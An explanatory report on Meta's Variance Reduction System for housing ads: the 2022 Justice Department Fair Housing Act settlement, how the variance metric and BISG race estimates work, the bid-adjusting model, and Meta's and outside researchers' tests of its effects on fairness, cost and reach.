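# Meta's Variance Reduction System and Guidehouse's compliance reviews

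## The housing-ad case and the 2022 settlement

The Variance Reduction System is software that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. The settlement resolved a case under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law that forbids discrimination in housing and housing advertising. While a housing ad is running, the system adjusts who sees it so that the actual audience more closely matches, in sex and estimated race, the people who could have seen it. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks every four months whether Meta meets targets that Meta and the department agreed on in January 2023.

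### Targeting and delivery

An ad on Meta's platforms gets its audience in two stages, and the advertiser controls only the first. In the targeting stage, the advertiser chooses who may see the ad, for example by location or interests. The users who fit those choices are the eligible audience. In the delivery stage, Meta's software selects which of them will see the ad, and those users are the actual audience. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) uses this distinction throughout its *Charge of Discrimination*, issued in March 2019 against Facebook, Inc., as Meta was then called.

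Meta delivers ads by auction. When a user's feed has room for an ad, Meta's software scores the ads that user is eligible to see. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022), the score combines the advertiser's bid, a prediction of how likely the user is to respond to the ad, and a measure of the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total score wins the space.

Because of that prediction, neutral targeting can still lead to skewed delivery. Suppose a landlord targets men and women alike, but the software predicts that men are more likely to click. The ad will then win more auctions to be shown to men than to women. Prices can also skew delivery. HUD cited a help page on which Facebook told advertisers that it would spend more of a budget on men if men were cheaper to reach. Advertisers could not easily correct the imbalance because, according to HUD, the system generally withheld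 ads from users with a low predicted response, even when the advertiser specifically wanted to reach them.

Researchers outside the company found such skews by running ads in pairs, which separates the effect of the platform's algorithms from that of the advertiser's choices. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) credit Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors with the first such study, which found delivery skewed by both gender and race.

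The settlement measures ad delivery by impressions rather than reach. An impression is one display of an ad to one user, while reach is the number of different people who see the ad at least once. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn, notes that an ad with 1,000 impressions could have a reach of one if the same person saw it every time. If 100 men each see an apartment ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have received equal numbers of impressions, but a hundred times as many men as women have seen the ad.

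### From the first complaints to the lawsuit

The dispute began over ad targeting. In 2016, the investigative news organization ProPublica reported that Facebook's advertising could allow discrimination, and the company promised a system to catch and review discriminatory ads. A year later, advertisers could still misuse the targeting tools. The Justice Department alleged that in November 2017 Facebook approved rental ads whose buyers had asked to exclude users with an African American "multicultural affinity". Facebook assigned this category to users and described it as an interest, not a race.

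The National Fair Housing Alliance and three local housing groups sued Facebook on March 27, 2018, and the company settled a year later. The new rules covered ads for housing, employment and credit. According to the ACLU's *Joint Statement* (2019), advertisers could no longer target these ads by gender, age, multicultural affinity or ZIP code, and had to use a minimum radius of 15 miles around any address or city center. Facebook also agreed to change its Lookalike Audience tool, which finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. These changes affected which users were eligible to see an ad, but the settlement did not require the company to change how it delivered ads within that audience.

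HUD had opened its own case in August 2018, and it issued its charge on March 28, 2019, one day before a judge approved the settlement with the housing groups. Facebook said the charge surprised it because it had been working with HUD and had already taken significant steps. Axios' *HUD files charges against Facebook over ad discrimination* (2019) reports that a company spokesperson said the talks failed because HUD insisted on access to sensitive user data without adequate safeguards. In April the company chose to have a federal court hear the charge, and the two sides then agreed to extend the government's deadline for suing. The Justice Department filed both its complaint and the settlement in the Southern District of New York on June 21, 2022.

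### The three objections

The government alleged discrimination based on all seven characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects: race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status (chiefly having children at home) and national origin. It objected separately to the targeting options, the lookalike tool and the delivery algorithms.

The department's plainest evidence concerned targeting options. Until 2019 a housing advertiser could exclude all women with one button. HUD's investigators tested the advertising interface and were able to exclude women, mothers, African American users by "affinity", and users with an interest in Islam, Judaism or service animals. The interface never displayed a warning that such an ad would break the law. Facebook had removed many of these options under the 2019 settlement, but the department considered the fix unreliable. It alleged that in April 2021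 advertisers could still target credit ads with options that Facebook had claimed to prohibit.

An advertiser could give Facebook's lookalike tool a list, such as its 100 best customers, and a machine-learning algorithm would find a much larger group of users who resembled them. After the 2019 settlement, Facebook stopped using sex, age, religious views and ZIP code as inputs to the version for housing ads, which it renamed Special Ad Audience. Outside researchers tested both tools with lists made up only of men. The old tool delivered the ad to an audience that was 99% male, and the new one to an audience that was still more than 95% male. Removing sex as an input changed little, evidently because other data about users carried most of the same information.

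The objection to the delivery algorithms was the new one, and the Variance Reduction System is Meta's response to it. The department supported the objection with its own tests. Investigators randomly selected real ads for single-family homes in two adjacent towns, one more than 60% African American and the other more than 90% White. They placed more than 150 ads aimed at people who lived near the towns but not in them, and built the eligible audience from equal numbers of Black and White users with similar income, sex and age. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times. It showed ads for homes in the mostly White town disproportionately to White users, and ads for homes in the mostly Black town disproportionately to Black users. Further tests indicated that users' expressed interest in one town or the other did not explain the pattern.

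This is a well-designed test of the central claim because the targeting was balanced by construction and the skew still appeared. However, the Justice Department called the steering "substantial and highly statistically significant" without publishing percentages, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the gap or compare it with the new system's later results.

The department also argued that past exclusions had skewed the training data. Users whom advertisers had excluded before 2019 never had the chance to click on those housing ads, so an algorithm that learns from past clicks would probably underestimate their interest and keep sending them fewer ads, even after the discriminatory options were gone.

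The Justice Department alleged both disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, in which a practice harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. In a press release, *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the department described the suit as its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

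Meta denied liability and wrongdoing. Because the parties settled before any testimony, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true or whether skewed delivery of this kind violates the Act.

### What Meta agreed to do

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which Judge John Koeltl approved on June 27, 2022, deals with each objection differently. Meta had to stop delivering housing ads through Special Ad Audience by December 31, 2022, and could no longer offer housing advertisers either that tool or the original Lookalike Audience. It also had to keep the 2019 limits on targeting options, which barred any option that directly describes a protected group or appears to be associated with one. Before adding any new option for housing ads, Meta had to give the department 30 days to object, and it needed the court's approval if the two sides could not agree.

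The agreement required Meta to build a new system for ad delivery that would reduce "variances" in impressions between an ad's eligible and actual audiences. The agreement defines the eligible audience as all users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and received at least one impression of any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The second condition excludes dormant accounts, to which Meta could not have shown the ad. The actual audience is everyone in the eligible audience who received at least one impression of the housing ad.

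The duty covers fewer characteristics than the complaint. The limits on targeting options protect all seven, but the new system has to correct delivery only for sex and for race or ethnicity, which Meta estimates because users do not report it. It does not have to correct for religion, disability or familial status. Ebadolahi criticizes this and notes that the system also does not address discrimination against combinations of characteristics, such as against Black women. The narrower scope roughly follows the government's evidence. The government's delivery tests measured race, and its test of the lookalike tool measured sex. The complaint contains no delivery test for the remaining characteristics, so it is unknown from this case whether delivery was skewed on those grounds too.

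The agreement covers Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, but not the Audience Network, the outside apps and websites where Meta also places ads. "Housing" includes mortgages, homeowner's insurance and appraisals as well as homes for rent or sale. Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads voluntarily.

Enforcement depended on targets for how far the system would have to reduce the variance. The parties could not set these in June 2022 because Meta had not built the system, so they gave themselves until December 16 to agree on them. If they failed, the whole settlement would lapse at the end of the year and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions, which for Meta meant facing the lawsuit. Damian Williams, the US attorney in Manhattan, said his office would go ahead with the litigation if Meta could not show sufficient change.

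If they succeeded, the agreement would run for four years, with the court keeping jurisdiction throughout. Meta would have to submit a compliance report every four months, and an independent reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness would verify it. Meta would propose the reviewer and pay the fees, but the department had to consent, and neither side could propose anyone it had already consulted in the matter. Meta had to give the reviewer the information "necessary to verify compliance", and disputes over what that included could go to the court.

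If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would fix the problem to the reviewer and the department, but it faced no automatic fine. After two consecutive misses, either side could open a formal dispute, and it could ask the judge for a remedy only if negotiation failed.

Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act. Its advertising revenue in 2021 was about $114.9 billion, so it took in that amount roughly every half minute. The penalty was too small to change Meta's conduct, and the settlement's value to the government lay almost entirely in the new system and the means of checking it.

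### The filing of January 9, 2023

At the end of December 2022 the parties told the court that they had an agreement in principle, and Judge Koeltl extended the deadline to January 9. In a joint letter that day, the Justice Department (2023) reported final agreement on the targets. These set minimum shares of housing ads that must stay within given limits of variance, and they rose in three steps over 2023. The agreement on targets triggered the longer term, so the settlement and the court's oversight would last until June 27, 2026. The court adopted the letter as an order, according to Guidehouse's first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023).

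Meta launched the system for US housing ads the same day, as its vice president of civil rights announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Under the Justice Department's agreement with Meta, once the system was due to be in place, the United States gave up its Fair Housing Act claims arising from the charge and the complaint. The release covered claims about all seven characteristics, including those for which Meta had no duty to correct delivery.

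## Measuring the gap between eligible and actual audiences

The January 2023 targets depend on a score called variance, which Meta calculates for each housing ad. Variance here is the share of the ad's impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the actual audience to match the eligible audience. It differs from statistical variance, which measures spread around an average. Each ad gets one score for sex, with two groups, and another for estimated race, with four (White, Hispanic, African American and Other).

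### How variance works

To find the variance, Meta takes the difference between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions, ignores the plus or minus sign, adds up the differences and halves the total:

Variance = ½ × Σ |actual share of group − eligible share of group|

Suppose the eligible audience for an apartment ad is 60% White, 15% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% Other, and the ad's impressions divide 70%, 10%, 12% and 8%. The differences are 10, 5, 3 and 2 percentage points, which add up to 20. The variance is half that sum, or 10%, because the sum counts every misplaced impression twice, once in the group that has too many and once in a group that has too few.

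The Justice Department's letter to the court calls this measure the Earth Mover's Distance, a general measure of how much must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Racial categories have no order, so every move counts the same and the calculation reduces to the formula above. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper by Meta's engineers, calls it the "shuffle distance".

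The formula does not account for why a gap exists. If women are less interested than men in a particular ad, the resulting skew counts as much as one caused by a faulty prediction or by chance. Meta points out in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) that comparisons in other fields do allow for relevant differences, such as qualifications in hiring and applicants' finances in lending. The simpler rule helps enforcement, though, because Meta cannot excuse a gap by attributing it to users' preferences, a claim that would be hard for an outsider to check.

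### Weighting the eligible audience

The actual shares come from counting the ad's impressions. Meta cannot know in advance who will open Facebook or Instagram while the ad is running, so it estimates the eligible shares from ad impressions over the previous 30 days. Under paragraph 10 of the Justice Department's settlement with Meta, each eligible user counts in proportion to the number of impressions "for any ads" that the user received during those 30 days.

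A group's eligible share is a share of past impressions, so it can differ from the group's share of eligible people. If 50 eligible men each saw 200 ads last month and 50 eligible women each saw 100, the men account for 10,000 of the 15,000 impressions, and their eligible share is two thirds. An ad that gives men two thirds of its impressions will have a variance of zero, even though half of the people who could have seen it are women.

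Published accounts differ on which impressions supply the weights. In its first report, Guidehouse described them as impressions of housing ads only, while Imana and colleagues describe them as impressions from all advertisers. The settlement supports the latter description, and in October 2024 Guidehouse corrected its own in a footnote that applies to all its earlier reports.

Housing-ad weights would have built past discrimination into the standard. For example, two groups of equal size might have members who each saw 1,000 ads last month, including 20 housing ads per member in one group and 5 in the other. Under the settlement's rule, each group's eligible share is 50%. With housing-ad weights, the shares would be 80% and 20%, and Meta could have met the standard by delivering housing ads in the same skewed proportions as before.

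Even the correct rule measures Meta's delivery against Meta's own earlier delivery. Ebadolahi argues that a nondiscrimination goal should not depend on prior delivery outcomes. The total number of ads a person sees probably depends mostly on how much time they spend on the platforms, so this dependence is a much smaller problem than it would have been with weights based on housing ads. The rule still gives heavy users more influence over the standard than light users.

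### Estimating race from surname and address

Meta determines users' sex from what they report in their profiles. It estimates their race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method the research organization RAND developed for data in which people have not stated their race.

BISG starts with the surname. Census tables show how the people with each common surname divide among racial and ethnic groups, which gives a first set of probabilities. The method then adjusts these using the person's ZIP code, or strictly the Census Bureau's approximation of it. It multiplies each group's probability by the fraction of that group's national population that lives in the ZIP code, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

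P(group | surname, ZIP code) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(ZIP code | group)

In an example with invented figures, half of the people with a certain surname are White and 30% are African American, but a person with that surname lives in an area with a large African American population.

| Group | Probability from surname | Residents of the ZIP code per 100,000 of the group nationwide | Product | Final probability |
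|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Hispanic | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | 6% |
| African American | 30% | 12 | 3.6 | 72% |
| Other | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 2% |

The products add up to 5.0, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. White was the most likely group based on surname alone, but adding the address changed the result. The calculation assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within each group.

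Meta then turns the probabilities into a single label. If one group's probability exceeds 50%, the person counts entirely as a member of that group. If none does, the person gets no label. Guidehouse traces this cut-off to a Meta white paper by Alao, Bogen and colleagues (2021), *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race*. A higher cut-off would make the labels more accurate but leave more people without one. Guidehouse considers 50% reasonable because the literature recommends 50% to 60%. Guidehouse also tested how much the choice affects the results.

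The cut-off creates errors that do not average out. If 100 people share the surname and ZIP code in the table, BISG's probabilities imply that about 72 are African American and 20 are White. Meta's rule counts all 100 as African American, whereas adding up the probabilities would have given the right totals on average.

Meta excludes an impression from the race variance if the user's race is unknown, and from the sex variance if the user's sex is unknown. An impression excluded from one may still count toward the other. According to Guidehouse, Meta classifies a user's race as "unknown" if it cannot estimate where the user lives, if the area has fewer than 100 adult residents, or if the ad's eligible or actual audience contains fewer than ten people. It classifies sex as unknown for anyone whose profile does not state male or female. The sex variance therefore does not protect users who report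 a sex other than male or female, since Meta could stop showing them housing ads without changing it.

### How accurate the estimates are

Imana and colleagues cite evidence that tools such as BISG can be "highly inaccurate", and warn that ignoring their errors can make disparities look smaller than they are. Suppose, for simplicity, that two groups have equal eligible shares and an ad's impressions divide 65% to 35%, a variance of 15%. If the method misclassifies a random fifth of each group as the other, the measured split is 59% to 41%. The measured variance is then 9%, so the ad passes a 10% limit even though its true variance is above it.

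BISG's errors are unlikely to be random. Because BISG relies on addresses, it will tend to label Black residents of mostly White areas as White, especially those with surnames common among White Americans. If Meta's software withheld housing ads from those residents in particular, the measure could miss much of the gap. This is a serious weakness in a housing case, where one of the harms at issue is steering people toward neighborhoods that match their race. Neither Meta nor Guidehouse has reported an error rate for Meta's users, so the size of the problem is unknown.

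Meta defends BISG mainly by citing privacy and precedent. Austin calls it a widely used method that relies on public census statistics. Before the settlement, *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021) said the company was responding to calls to measure whether people's experiences differed by race, and had consulted civil rights groups, privacy experts and regulators. Meta says outside experts advised it to avoid collecting, holding or inferring race in a form that could identify individuals, and acknowledges that this limited its technical options.

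These are good reasons to prefer an estimate to a permanent file of users' races, and without some estimate there would be no race target. But they have no bearing on how accurate the estimate is. The settlement permits other methods, so the parties could have adopted a better one without amending the settlement.

### The noise added for privacy

Meta also tries to keep the estimates from revealing anything about individuals. According to Timmaraju and colleagues, each time Meta shows a housing ad, it adds the viewer's surname and ZIP code to a batch for that ad. When the batch reaches a set size, a separate tool runs BISG and returns only totals for each group. Meta adds random noise to the totals, adds the results to a running count for the ad, and clears the batch.

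The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published total can reveal about any one person. Each noisy count is slightly too high or low, so nobody can be sure from it whether a particular impression was included. Lowering a setting called epsilon adds noise and strengthens privacy.

Each batch gets its own noise, so the total error grows more slowly than the number of impressions. Suppose the typical error is 5 impressions in a batch of 100, or 5%. After 100 batches, the typical error is about 50 impressions in 10,000, or 0.5%. Ads with many impressions therefore get more reliable scores than ads with few. Guidehouse tested how much the noise changes the results.

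Imana and colleagues object that Meta did not disclose the batch size or epsilon to the public or to the reviewer. The claim about the reviewer seems at least partly wrong, because Guidehouse says that the January 6, 2023 agreement on targets between Meta and the Justice Department defines the parameters of the noise. Independent researchers still lack these parameters, so they cannot tell whether a discrepancy in their own tests comes from the noise or from ad delivery.

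Imana and colleagues also question the need for the noise, since BISG is public and anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can run it. That is a good argument against treating the race estimate as a secret, but a weaker one against adding any noise, because the noise also hides whether a particular person saw a particular ad.

### Coverage and the 2023 targets

Variance describes one ad. To judge Meta's performance as a whole, the parties used coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a set threshold. They chose two thresholds, 10% and 5%, and set separate targets for sex and estimated race. The Justice Department's letter of January 9, 2023, gives the following minimum coverage:

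| Ads counted | Characteristic | Variance threshold | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
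| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

The last column also applied for the rest of the agreement's term. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions do not count toward any target. The first group of ads includes the second. The letter describes ads with more than 1,000 impressions as the "vast majority" of housing ads on Meta's platforms. According to Guidehouse, an ad counted during 2023 only if it started and finished within the same four-month reporting period. Since 2024, an ad has counted in the period in which it finished, whenever it started.

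The targets for larger ads are higher in every case, probably in part because of chance. If an audience is half men and half women and each impression goes to a man or a woman at random, about 8% of ads with 300 impressions will have a variance above 5%. With 1,000 impressions, fewer than 1 ad in 500 will.

Meta can meet its targets even if many ads have skewed audiences. Under the final targets for larger ads, 19% may exceed 10% variance by estimated race. The targets don't limit how far these ads exceed it, so an ad at 11% counts the same as one at 60%. For sex, 8.3% may exceed the threshold. If these were all different ads, more than a quarter could fail on one characteristic or the other while Meta met both targets.

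It is also unclear from the table how much improvement the targets required, because the letter to the court does not give the coverage before the system started. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release about the targets, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, says the government had concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" variances.

### What a good score can hide

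An ad can have a low variance even if one group never saw it. Suppose a group makes up 8% of the eligible audience but receives no impressions, and its share goes to the other groups. The variance is 8%, which passes the 10% threshold. If the eligible audience is 90% White, an ad shown only to White users has a variance of exactly 10% and still passes. The measure is therefore weakest for small minorities, such as Black residents of a mostly White region. A rule that compared each group's actual share with its own eligible share would catch these cases.

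The scores can miss other exclusions. "Other" combines Asian Americans, Native Americans and everyone else outside the three named groups, so an ad could reach only some of them without affecting its score. Sex and race are also scored separately. If an eligible audience contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, an ad delivered evenly to only Black men and White women has zero variance for both sex and race, even though it reaches no Black women or White men.

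Counting impressions instead of people creates a further gap. Imana and colleagues' earlier example of 100 men and one woman has a variance of zero if men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience. That example is extreme, but a milder version is plausible, in which an ad reaches 500 men an average of 1.2 times each and 200 women an average of three times each. Each group would receive 600 impressions, but two and a half times as many men as women would have seen the apartment ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach, the number of people who see an ad. Because variance depends only on shares, it also cannot detect leveling down, in which the better-served group loses impressions and nobody gains.

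The measure uses the advertiser's chosen audience as its baseline, so it does not detect skewed targeting. If a landlord uploads a customer list that is 90% male, the eligible audience will be about 90% male, and an ad delivered in that proportion shows no gap. Meta argues that this baseline is reasonable because targeting options are already limited, and says the government agreed to it. Those limits make the baseline more defensible, though still not neutral.

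Imana and colleagues encountered this problem in their tests. They uploaded lists of North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. Meta matched some groups to user accounts more often than others, so the resulting audiences were about 57% White and 55% female. With the system switched on, ads reached users in nearly those proportions rather than equally.

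Finally, coverage counts every ad equally, whether it had a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets with small ads and leave the largest ones skewed. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using a sample of about 33,000 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024, a category for which Meta publishes data on spending and audience size. Meta's targets allow 19% of ads to exceed 10% variance by estimated race, and the largest 19% of ads in the sample accounted for 78.9% of its 1.3 billion impressions.

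This calculation shows what the terms permit, which may differ from what Meta did. It assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do, which Imana and colleagues consider consistent with other data from Meta. There is some reason to expect the opposite pattern in practice, because Meta predicted that the system would work better on ads with many impressions, which give it more chances to measure and correct delivery. The reviewer could settle the question by reporting, as Imana and colleagues recommend, how many impressions belong to the ads that miss the thresholds.

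## How the system changes delivery, and what tests of it show

The Variance Reduction System adjusts an ad's bids. Advertisers do not control these adjustments and receive no report of them. Meta and outside researchers each tested the system and found that it narrows the gap between eligible and actual audiences. The outside researchers also found that ads cost more and reached fewer people with the system on.

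### One ad in the auction

Meta combines the three parts of an ad's auction score as follows:

Total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will respond. Advertisers usually set a budget and leave the individual bids to Meta. The system adds one more number:

Total value = (bid × estimated action rate × multiplier) + quality score

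Suppose an apartment ad has a bid times action rate of 2 and a quality score of 1. Its total is 3, so it loses to the best competing ad, which scores 5. If the system multiplies the bid times action rate by 2.5, the apartment ad's total rises to 6 and it wins. According to Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023), the system makes this change through "pacing", an existing part of the auction that keeps a campaign from spending its budget too quickly.

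A new ad starts without adjustment. After each batch of impressions, Meta updates the ad's noisy counts and compares them with the eligible audience. The system uses that comparison in every auction the ad enters until the next count, and the cycle repeats until the campaign ends. In Meta's example of a count every 15 impressions, an ad with 15,000 impressions goes through 1,000 cycles and an ad with 150 goes through only 10. The counts also arrive with a delay, so the system can keep correcting a gap that has already closed.

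Timmaraju and colleagues explain that the model receives only the direction of each group's gap, not its size, and that every upward adjustment uses the same multiplier. An ad that is 2 percentage points short of women therefore gets the same adjustment as one that is 30 points short. If the gap is small, the noise can reverse its apparent direction, and the system will then adjust delivery in the wrong direction until the next count.

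Meta's engineers used past auctions to set the size of the boost. They calculated the multiplier that each housing ad would have needed to come first, then chose one that would have been large enough about 40% of the time. They also tested a version that lowers bids, with a multiplier that would have put the ad last about 85% of the time.

### Training a model without race or sex labels

The model determines which users' auctions call for a higher bid from a summary of each user, which is a list of numbers derived from the person's past activity. It does not receive any user's sex or estimated race. A separate model produces these summaries by learning to predict which ads people click on. Meta excludes protected characteristics and data derived directly from them from the inputs, and it recalculates the summaries every day.

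Meta trains the bidding model in a simulator that replays logged auctions. The simulator raises bids at random and groups the resulting impressions into batches. It gives each batch a single reward, equal to the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved groups. If women are underserved and seven impressions in a batch of ten go to women and three to men, the reward is 4, plus or minus some noise added for privacy.

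The reward does not identify which of the ten viewers were women. The model gives each viewer a score based on that viewer's summary, and training adjusts the model until the scores in each batch add up to roughly the right reward. Over many batches, summaries common among women come to receive positive scores when women are underserved. Meta also trains the model on a mirrored copy of each batch, with the underserved and overserved groups swapped, so that it gets equal practice in both directions.

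This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions. Raising a bid does not affect which user comes next, so the model only has to predict the immediate reward. Once trained, it does not keep learning while it adjusts real ads.

In effect, the model learns to infer people's probable group from their behavior. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using sex and race directly. Meta acknowledges that the summaries probably correlate with demographics, but says they also reflect unrelated influences, such as current events and the time of day. Keeping the labels out of the model benefits privacy because Meta can run it without a record of each person's race. But the bidding still varies with race and sex, as it must for the system to work.

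Meta trained one model for sex and another for estimated race. The system raises the bid for a user only when both models select an increase. If an ad is reaching too few women and too few Black users, both models will tend to select an increase only for Black women. Black men and White women also belong to underserved groups, but only one model selects an increase for them, so the bid is not raised. In the version that also lowers bids, every "no increase" becomes a decrease, so the ad would become less likely to win for Black men, White women and White men. Timmaraju and colleagues tried giving more weight to the characteristic with the larger gap, but found that equal weights worked best.

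### Meta's results

Meta tested both versions in the simulator and then for two weeks on its live ad system. The engineers measured the share of ads with at least 300 impressions that had more than 10% variance. The table shows how much that share fell compared with ads the system did not control.

| Test | Version | Reduction for sex | Reduction for estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Raises bids only | 84.1% | 50.8% |
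| Simulator | Raises and lowers bids | 92.3% | 67.7% |
| Live ads | Raises bids only | 53.8% | 30.5% |
| Live ads | Raises and lowers bids | 76.4% | 54.0% |

Results were worse on live ads than in simulation. The engineers attribute this to the demands of the live infrastructure and to differences between simulated and real auctions. Lowering bids helped a great deal in both settings. The paper does not specify which version Meta put into general use.

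These are relative reductions, and Timmaraju and colleagues do not give the starting levels. A 54% reduction for race would leave about 18% of housing ads above the limit if 40% had exceeded it before, but fewer than 5% if the starting figure was 10%. They also report nothing about cost, reach or the total number of impressions, so their results cannot show whether underserved groups saw more housing ads or other groups saw fewer.

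### The paired-ad experiments

Imana and colleagues tested the system using only tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once with no label. They used ads that weren't for housing, because real housing ads must carry the label.

They chose six ads: two for universities and one each for insurance, financial products, a hair product and golf. They expected the hair product ad to skew toward Black women and the golf ad toward White men. They tested each ad for race and for sex on three audiences, which made 36 pairs of copies. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours, so the whole set cost at most $1,440. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions, and none had fewer than 1,100.

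Meta does not report viewers' race to advertisers, but it does report their media market, the region that local television stations serve. The researchers uploaded Black voters from some North Carolina markets and White voters from others, so they could tell the race on a viewer's voter record from the viewer's location. This measure of race did not depend on Meta's estimates from surname and address.

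The race variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, and fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 with it. The sex variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads, so there was little to correct, though the system reduced some of these gaps further. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the system works for race, but provide much less evidence about sex.

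The race result is partly circular. The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. If they had all gone to audiences that were 80% White, the estimated baseline would also have been 80% White.

Two other facts make this less of a problem. The system delivered ads with opposite tendencies, such as the golf and hair-product ads, to similar audiences. Those audiences nearly matched the makeup of the voters' accounts. The researchers' estimate of that makeup counted people rather than their past impressions, so it is only an approximate check on Meta's baseline.

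The two copies of each ad also ran on different audiences, because otherwise they would have competed for the same people. Other advertisers may have bid more for one audience than the other. That could distort the result for a single pair, but it is very unlikely to have produced the same result for race 18 times. A more systematic weakness is that the researchers did not repeat the tests with the Black and White markets swapped. They skipped this to save money and because earlier work had found that swapping them made little difference. In these audiences, location also predicted race perfectly, which may have made the system's task easier than with ordinary ads.

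### Cost, reach and leveling down

With the housing label, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. A $20 budget that would have reached 1,000 people without the label would reach about 900 with it. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta passes the cost of reducing variance on to advertisers, and that fewer people see ads for important opportunities as a result.

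A plausible reason is that the system moves delivery away from the cheapest responses, which Meta's ordinary auction is designed to find. The system makes the ad compete harder for some users it would otherwise have lost, and may also make it lose users it would have won cheaply, so a fixed budget reaches fewer people.

The drop in reach matters most if it reflects leveling down, which the variance measure cannot detect. For example, if an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women from an eligible audience split evenly by sex, cutting the number of men to 400 would remove the gap without showing the ad to any more women.

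The researchers looked for leveling down in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad. In four of them, both groups saw the ad less often when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain as many. These figures are from the corrected version of the paper, which fixed an error in the results for men. Six pairs using one ad cannot establish how common leveling down is among housing ads, but they show that it can happen in practice.

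The cost result is less certain than the race result because the housing label does more than switch on the system. Meta also removes sensitive inputs from the models that predict users' responses to housing, job and credit ads. These include characteristics users report in their profiles and interest categories Meta withdrew from advertisers in 2019. Less accurate predictions could raise costs and reduce reach even if the system did nothing. The label also restricts targeting, although that probably mattered little here because both copies used the same kind of uploaded list. The experiments measured the combined effect of these changes, but Imana and colleagues attribute all of it to the system.

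Their paper includes no response from Meta. Meta's closest statement on cost came two years earlier, when it wrote that pacing multipliers "do not necessarily change how much advertisers pay", because the price also depends on competing ads, ad quality and other factors. This is true of a single auction, but the average cost over a whole campaign could still be higher.

### Splitting the budget instead

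Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler way to balance an audience. They divided the $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the system. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. They argue that the system's extra cost therefore results from Meta's design and is not needed to meet the settlement's goal.

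That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers report reach and cost for these comparisons but not variance, and they note that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, so it is unclear whether splitting the budget would meet the settlement's targets. The split campaigns also ran without the system, and presumably without the housing label, so they may have benefited from the more accurate predictions Meta allows for ordinary ads.

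In a later experiment on Google, splitting a campaign by gender reduced the skew toward men but did not eliminate it. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a state agency that was advertising a website for small-business owners and wanted to reach men and women equally. In the original campaign, which was set to maximize clicks, men received 55.0% of the impressions whose viewers Google had labelled male or female. With separate male and female campaigns on equal budgets, the men's share fell to 52.2%. It stayed above half because women cost more to reach, so the same money bought fewer impressions for them.

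Targeting each sex separately also cost substantially more than running one untargeted campaign. Costs fell when the campaigns also included people whose sex Google could not infer, but men then received 54.7% of the labelled impressions, so the balance hardly improved. In a second campaign, which aimed for further clicks on the agency's website, men started with slightly less than half of the impressions, and separate targeting overcorrected by raising their share to 52.6%.

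These results come from search ads on another platform, so they do not contradict the finding that splitting was cheaper than Meta's system. They suggest that balancing an audience can cost more than not balancing it, whichever method a platform uses. Budgets would also need regular adjustment because prices differ between groups.

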